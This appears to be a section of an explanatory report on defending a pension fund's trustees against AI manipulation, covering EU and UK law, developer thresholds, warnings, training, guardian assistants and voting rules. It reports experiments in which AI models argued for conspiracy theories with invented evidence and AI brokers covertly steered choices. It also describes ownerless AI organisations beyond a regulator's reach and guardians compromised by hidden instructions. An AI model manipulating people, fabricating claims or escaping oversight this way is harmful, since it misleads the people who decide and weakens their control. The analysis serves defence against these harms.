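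Britain's National Security Act 2023 makes foreign interference an offence punishable by up to 14 years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the accused used misrepresentation, coercion or some other crime, acted for a foreign power or intended to benefit one, and either intended to interfere with matters such as elections, public functions or people's basic rights or was reckless about doing so. True information can count as misrepresentation if it is presented in a misleading way. The offence doesn't require financial or psychological injury, so it can cover an attempt to change political opinion that Article 5 would miss. It doesn't cover a private company that manipulates people purely for its own profit.

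### Four rivals

Suppose the teachers' fund is in an EU country and a rival's AI flatters the trustees, misstates risks and invents deadlines. The table applies EU law to every rival except the hostile state, for which the British offence is more useful.

| Rival | Who could face legal action | What the authorities must prove | Whether a slow shift in values counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic firm | The firm and perhaps its AI supplier | A banned technique, a distorted decision and significant harm | Only if it leads to significant harm |
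| Foreign firm selling locally | The firm and perhaps its AI supplier | The same, and a link to the EU market or to people who use the AI's output there | Only if it leads to significant harm |
| Hostile state | Its agents, and rarely the state itself | Misrepresentation or similar conduct, a link to the state, and intended or reckless interference | Not by itself, but interference can count without personal harm |
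| AI-run organisation with no local presence | Anyone who released it or uses it | The same as for a foreign firm, and that a particular person or company is responsible | Only if it leads to significant harm |

The law is most likely to work against the domestic firm. The authorities can question its staff, examine its records and collect a fine. The firm's AI supplier could also be liable if the supplier should have foreseen the misuse and took no reasonable precautions. Trustees who have been won over are unlikely to complain to a regulator, but anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can, so one dissenting trustee or suspicious teacher would be enough. Whether the teachers could also sue for their losses depends mostly on national law.

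A foreign firm has the same duties, but its records, engineers and money may be abroad, and the AI Office has no power to enter premises outside the EU. A company that wants to keep selling to Europeans still has a good reason to cooperate, but one that wanted only the teachers' savings could complete the deal, move the money and ignore the fine.

A hostile state could argue that its campaign served national security and so fell outside the AI Act. It is unclear whether this argument would succeed, because the Commission discusses that exclusion mainly in terms of EU members' own security. The answer may matter little, since a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to cooperate with a regulator anyway. Regulators can more easily reach the companies that supply its AI. The Russian and Iranian campaigns that OpenAI exposed used ChatGPT, and a company that sells a chatbot to the public in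 the EU must take reasonable measures against foreseeable manipulation.

Prosecutors could use the British offence to charge the people who carried out such a campaign. Local researchers like those the Russians hired would have a defence if they neither knew nor should have known who they were working for. The offence also applies less obviously to a pension fund than to an election, so prosecutors would have to explain how persuading the fund's trustees interfered with someone's rights or with Britain's interests.

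The EU ban has a gap for AI-run organisations. The European Commission accepts that an AI system can have a manipulative objective of its own, so the ban can cover manipulation that no human intended. But the ban applies to providers and deployers, who must be people, companies, public authorities or other bodies. If an AI system had no owner, it could do everything that Article 5 describes and the regulator would have nobody to fine.

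Whoever released the system could be liable as its provider if they put it on the EU market, even free of charge. That liability might deter some of the people who, according to *On the Loose*, intend to release such agents deliberately. It would do little once the system was running, especially if its creator was anonymous or dead. The system might also have changed so much since its release that a court would doubt its creator could have foreseen what it did.

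Such a system would still need computers, bank accounts and probably some human help. Article 5 would cover a European company that used the system to approach the trustees. It probably wouldn't cover a bank that held the system's money or a data centre that rented it computers, because neither would provide or use the AI. Governments would have to use other powers to cut off those services, such as sanctions or rules against money laundering.

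## Protective measures and how well they work

Laws against manipulation work only if there is someone to punish, but owners can protect themselves even from a rival that has no owner. They can limit who talks to them, learn to recognise manipulation, have an AI assistant watch for it, or take longer over large decisions. The companies that build AI models can also make them harder to misuse. Each of these measures slows growth, so it is worth having only if it reduces losses to persuasion by more than it slows growth.

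### Developers' rules for their own models

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds for abilities that could lead to severe harm if the company took no precautions. A model crosses the threshold for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, making severe harm more likely. Google tests new models for signs that they are approaching this threshold. It would release a model that crossed it only after an internal review accepted a written argument that the remaining risk was tolerable.

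Google calls the threshold exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage. Google DeepMind (2026) links the threshold to the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. Google recommends less protection against theft for a model that reaches the threshold than for one that could automate AI research, partly because manipulation causes harm slowly and society can defend itself. Much of the protection therefore has to come from outside the company.

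When Google decides whether to release a model, it may also consider whether other public models have the same ability with weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add little risk. That is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the company for relying on its own judgment with little outside accountability.

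In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks in its Preparedness Framework. It chose to rely instead on rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, like those that later exposed the Russian and Iranian campaigns. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 had thresholds for weapons and automated AI research but none for persuasion. The company covered influence operations in its usage policy.

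A formal threshold is a poor guide to how a model behaves. Costello and colleagues told four models to argue for conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 88% | 89% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 94% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 97% | 41% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 21% | 4% |

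Gemini's behaviour doesn't breach Google's framework, because the threshold for manipulation covers only severe harm. But the figures in the table would still matter to an investment firm that wanted to mislead nine trustees, even though its plot would be far too small to count as severe.

Developers could also require their models to argue truthfully. That rule greatly weakened GPT-4o's arguments for conspiracy theories but had no measurable effect on its arguments against them, so it hinders honest persuaders little. When the model argued for the theories, the rule cut the share of its claims that were false from 23% to 6%. In the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theories still rose by about 5 points. None of these rules binds a rival that runs its own model.

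### Limits on contact

The trustees could refuse to talk to the firm, but they would lose useful information, and isolation can sacrifice more growth than it saves. A milder rule would let outsiders send only short written proposals, perhaps once a quarter. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments partly support this idea, because their AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did.

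A modest page limit may achieve nothing, however. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. Cutting its side of the conversation from about 1,200 words to 600 removed only a third of its claims and did not detectably weaken its effect. Forbidding it to use evidence or reasoned counterarguments weakened the effect sharply. A page limit strict enough to protect the trustees might exclude most of the facts in a proposal, which they need to recognise a good investment.

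These experiments limited what an AI could write. They did not test a board that restricted its own contacts, and the firm could get around such a rule by approaching a trustee's friends or consultants.

### Labels and warnings

The trustees could keep talking to outsiders and rely on being told when one is an AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot makers to ensure that users know they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this kind of disclosure on 1,500 British adults in the week before the rule took effect. Each discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it.

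Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one. The label probably failed because at least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI. Labels have not helped with written messages either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments that moved their views by almost 10 points on average. The effect did not differ significantly between arguments labeled as written by an AI, arguments labeled as written by a human expert, and arguments with no label.

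A third group in the British experiment also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. They argued back more and favoured heavier penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot. But this kind of disclosure depends on an honest persuader, and a firm manipulating the trustees would not show them its instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

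A general warning about AI persuasion can be given without the persuader's cooperation. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 American participants that people can instruct AI models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. The warning reduced the AI's effect on their political views by 48%. Telling people which side the AI would take was not measurably more effective than the general warning. Trust in AI as a whole hardly changed.

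The warning's absolute effect was small, about 2 points out of 100. Warnings may also work less well against factual arguments. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the AI's effect on their belief in conspiracy theories, though the experiment was too small to rule out a reduction by half. If warnings leave well-supported corrections intact, the trustees would lose less good advice by using them, but would also get less protection against a rival with many facts on its side.

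The pension fund could show its trustees a warning before every outside conversation at almost no cost. But Orchinik and Rand measured the effect of a warning only right after one conversation, and people who see the same notice every day may stop reading it.

### Advance training against manipulation

Training could prepare trustees for techniques they haven't met yet. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) analysed 214,646 fact-checked claims and sorted the persuasion strategies in them into 13 categories, such as borrowed authority and appeals to fear. They then taught these categories to some of 749 American adults, who practised on three examples before rating how believable 20 new claims were.

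On a seven-point scale, training widened the gap between people's ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The gain was 0.42 points for unfamiliar subjects and almost zero for familiar ones. Belief in true claims did not fall, so the training did not make people cynical. The training might help a trustee reading about an unfamiliar kind of investment, but probably not one who already knows the subject.

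Earlier research also had mixed results, according to the review in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026). An analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people found that such training improved their judgment. In five other studies, people trained to spot emotional manipulation got better at spotting it, but they got better at telling true from false only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Most of these studies used posts or headlines, which don't adapt to the reader as a chatbot does.

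Practice with an AI may not leave lasting skills. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that talking to a fact-checking AI reduced people's belief in false claims but did not make them better at judging claims on their own later. Trustees who wanted that protection would have to keep using the AI.

### Assistants that watch for manipulation

In 2023, Davidson proposed a way to build such an assistant in *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI*. It resembles the way security teams attack their own software to find weaknesses:

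1. Developers train one AI to persuade people of both true and false claims.
2. Another AI studies the conversations and looks for techniques that work just as well for falsehoods as for truths. It must describe each one clearly enough for a person to recognise it.
3. Developers train simpler detector AIs to spot these techniques, and people check samples of their work.
4. The persuader trains again, this time against people who have detectors. It has to invent new techniques, which the detectors then learn.

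Davidson hoped that honest persuaders would end up using arguments that work only for true claims, because the detectors would recognise those as a good sign. One reader objected that the project would produce a list of very effective ways to deceive people, which criminals and autocrats would want. The reader compared the project to making viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Davidson thought the approach could have large benefits or very small ones, and wanted experiments.

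*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) argues more broadly for AI agents as an "epistemic backstop" against manipulation, and suggests they could help people in high-stakes dealings with someone who knows much more. Three trials from 2026 tested assistants simpler than Davidson's.

| Assistant | People in the trial | What the researchers measured | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
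| Private advice from another AI (Wachowiak and colleagues) | 120 | Decisions that went the hostile AI's way | 65.4% | 30.4% |
| Flags on manipulative replies (Smith and colleagues) | 488 | Shift towards the hostile AI's aim, out of 100 | 15.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Warnings at the moment of manipulation (Poonsiriwong and colleagues) | 150, in five groups | Manipulative recommendations that people followed | 71.7% | 53.7% |

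*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing the trustees' situation. In one task, participants chose between three simulated funds with the help of an AI broker, which sometimes had a hidden reason to prefer a fund with high fees. An AI "warden" read the conversation and could privately advise the participant, but it couldn't block anything. It reduced the broker's success rate in this task by 45 percentage points. The warden helped least when people were choosing whom to hire, where the 19-point reduction could be due to chance.

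*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reports the most impressive result, but its flags came from the manipulating AI's own record of which technique it was about to use. A real assistant would not have that record and would probably do worse. When the team tried an AI that had only the text of the conversation, its agreement with human judges rarely exceeded chance, and the judges agreed only moderately with one another. The flags also reduced people's trust in the manipulating AI more than their willingness to follow its advice.

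Poonsiriwong and colleagues used a detector that worked from the conversation alone. Its warnings changed what people did but didn't make them noticeably better at spotting manipulation, and 80% of participants never reported a manipulative reply. Briefing people beforehand had no significant effect, and making them type an answer to each warning had no clear benefit. The trial had only about 30 people in each group, so it could have missed moderate effects.

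None of these trials measured whether the protection lasted beyond the session. An assistant that is always present may not need a lasting effect, unless people start to ignore it.

### The cost of false alarms

Wachowiak and colleagues also paired the warden with honest advisers, and found that it made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to take the decision the adviser was helping them towards. By these figures, if a manipulated decision costs the fund as much as a missed good one, the warden is worth using only when more than about a fifth of the fund's advisers are hostile. If a manipulated decision costs ten times as much, that threshold falls to 2.4%.

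The fund should therefore use such an assistant for decisions where a mistake would be very expensive, such as a merger, and perhaps leave it out of routine trades. Better instructions might also reduce false alarms. When Guo and colleagues gave their list of persuasion strategies to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rated true claims as less credible. After they added a reminder that persuasive language doesn't prove a claim false, the model rated true claims higher and false ones lower.

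### When the guardian is the persuader

An assistant that protects the trustees from persuasion has to persuade them itself, so whoever controls it can influence the trustees through an adviser they have learned to trust. The firm might bribe the assistant's supplier or tamper with the assistant's training. It could also hide instructions in its own proposals, which the assistant has to read. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, so a fund that taught its trustees to rely on the assistant could increase the damage if the assistant were compromised.

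A guardian can distort decisions even if nobody has corrupted it. In the fund-choosing task, the warden sometimes treated an honest broker's focus on the best average return as a sign of manipulation, and reinforced some people's existing inclination to avoid the worst case. Participants still rated their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5 on average. A guardian with a consistent bias like this could slowly change how a whole coalition invests.

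A rough calculation shows how reliable the guardian has to be. It assumes that a corrupt guardian always gets its way, that an honest one performs as the warden did, including false alarms, and that a manipulated decision again does ten times as much harm as missing a good one. If every outside adviser were hostile, the fund would benefit even from a guardian with almost a 50% chance of being corrupt. But if only 1 in 10 advisers is hostile, the guardian does more harm than good once it has more than about a 3% chance of being corrupt. In that case it has to be considerably more trustworthy than the advisers it screens, because it is involved in every decision and most of them are honest.

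One reply is to give the guardian little power. The warden gave private advice that nobody had to follow. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose a detector model that anyone can download, so that owners could eventually run it on their own computers. A guardian also doesn't have to be as capable as the AI it watches. In Wachowiak and colleagues' simulations, wardens much weaker than the hostile AI still reduced its success rate by 21 percentage points on average. The fund could therefore use a simple model that specialists have examined thoroughly and that would be less skilled at manipulation itself.

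Owners could also consult several advisers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% when two AI debaters argued for opposite answers, but did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer, right or wrong. Groups with weighted votes did best, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%.

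This is encouraging, but each question had a correct answer, and the researchers made sure one debater defended it. The question of whether a pension fund should want to grow as large as possible has no correct answer. Two corrupted advisers could also stage a debate in which both sides steered the fund toward the firm. Carro and colleagues found no reliable gain when weaker AI models acted as judges, so the fund couldn't safely replace its trustees with a panel of such models.

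Using several advisers helps only if they fail independently. If each of three advisers independently has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least two are corrupt is less than 1%. If all three run on the same model, one attack could capture them all, and the chance stays near 5%. Both debaters in Carro's study, for example, were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Advisers from different companies would be safer, although the prompt injection competition showed that some attacks work on models from several companies.

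### Slower and shared decisions

Waiting periods and joint approval don't require anyone, human or AI, to recognise manipulation. The fund could let its trustees change their minds whenever they like, but require a waiting period and more than a bare majority to move a large sum. Its AI would refuse to make the transfer until both conditions were met.

A waiting period works because persuasion usually fades. In the chatbot test that preceded the eight-week trial of covert persuasion, less than a fifth of the effect remained after nine weeks. But a short wait may not be enough. In the small study by Teng and colleagues, the changes in moral judgments had not faded after two weeks.

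In the earlier example of nine trustees, one conversation has a 21% chance of converting each opponent. If the effect fades as it did in the chatbot test, that chance falls to about 3.7% after nine weeks. The table shows how often the firm would win, assuming that trustees decide independently, existing supporters stay, and the firm doesn't renew its efforts during the wait.

| Rule | All nine start opposed | Four already support the firm |
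|---|---|---|
| Five votes, no wait | 2.4% | 69% |
| Seven votes, no wait | 0.04% | 6.6% |
| Five votes after nine weeks | Under 0.001% | 17% |
| Seven votes after nine weeks | Almost zero | 0.05% |

On a divided board, requiring seven votes and imposing a waiting period both help a great deal, especially together. These results don't come from real boards, and the most important assumption behind them is that the trustees change their minds independently. If all nine trustees used the same corrupted adviser, they might change sides together, and requiring seven votes would add almost no protection. A waiting period works better when the trustees restrict contact with the firm until they have voted, because the firm would otherwise keep talking to them.

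The rule can cost little if it applies only to unusual transfers, though a nine-week wait before every trade would be ruinous. Suppose unusual transfers amount to 5% of the fund each year and the delay costs an average of 2% of their value. The fund then grows 0.1 percentage points more slowly each year, so the rule is worthwhile if it cuts yearly losses to persuasion by more than 0.1% of the fund.

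Supermajorities have another drawback, because a rival with a few supporters can use them to block action against it. The fund could avoid this by requiring seven votes to send money away permanently, while letting any three trustees pause a transfer and a simple majority bring money back. The trustees might still have to move money quickly, for example if the bank holding it were about to fail. They could allow immediate transfers to a short list of safe accounts they had approved in advance.

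The firm's easiest target may then be the rule itself. Trustees who would reject the merger might accept a proposal to "modernise" the approval process, because it sounds less alarming. The fund can guard against this by requiring the same wait and the same seven votes to change the rule. Its bank could also check the dates and signatures separately, so that corrupting the fund's AI would not be enough to release the money.
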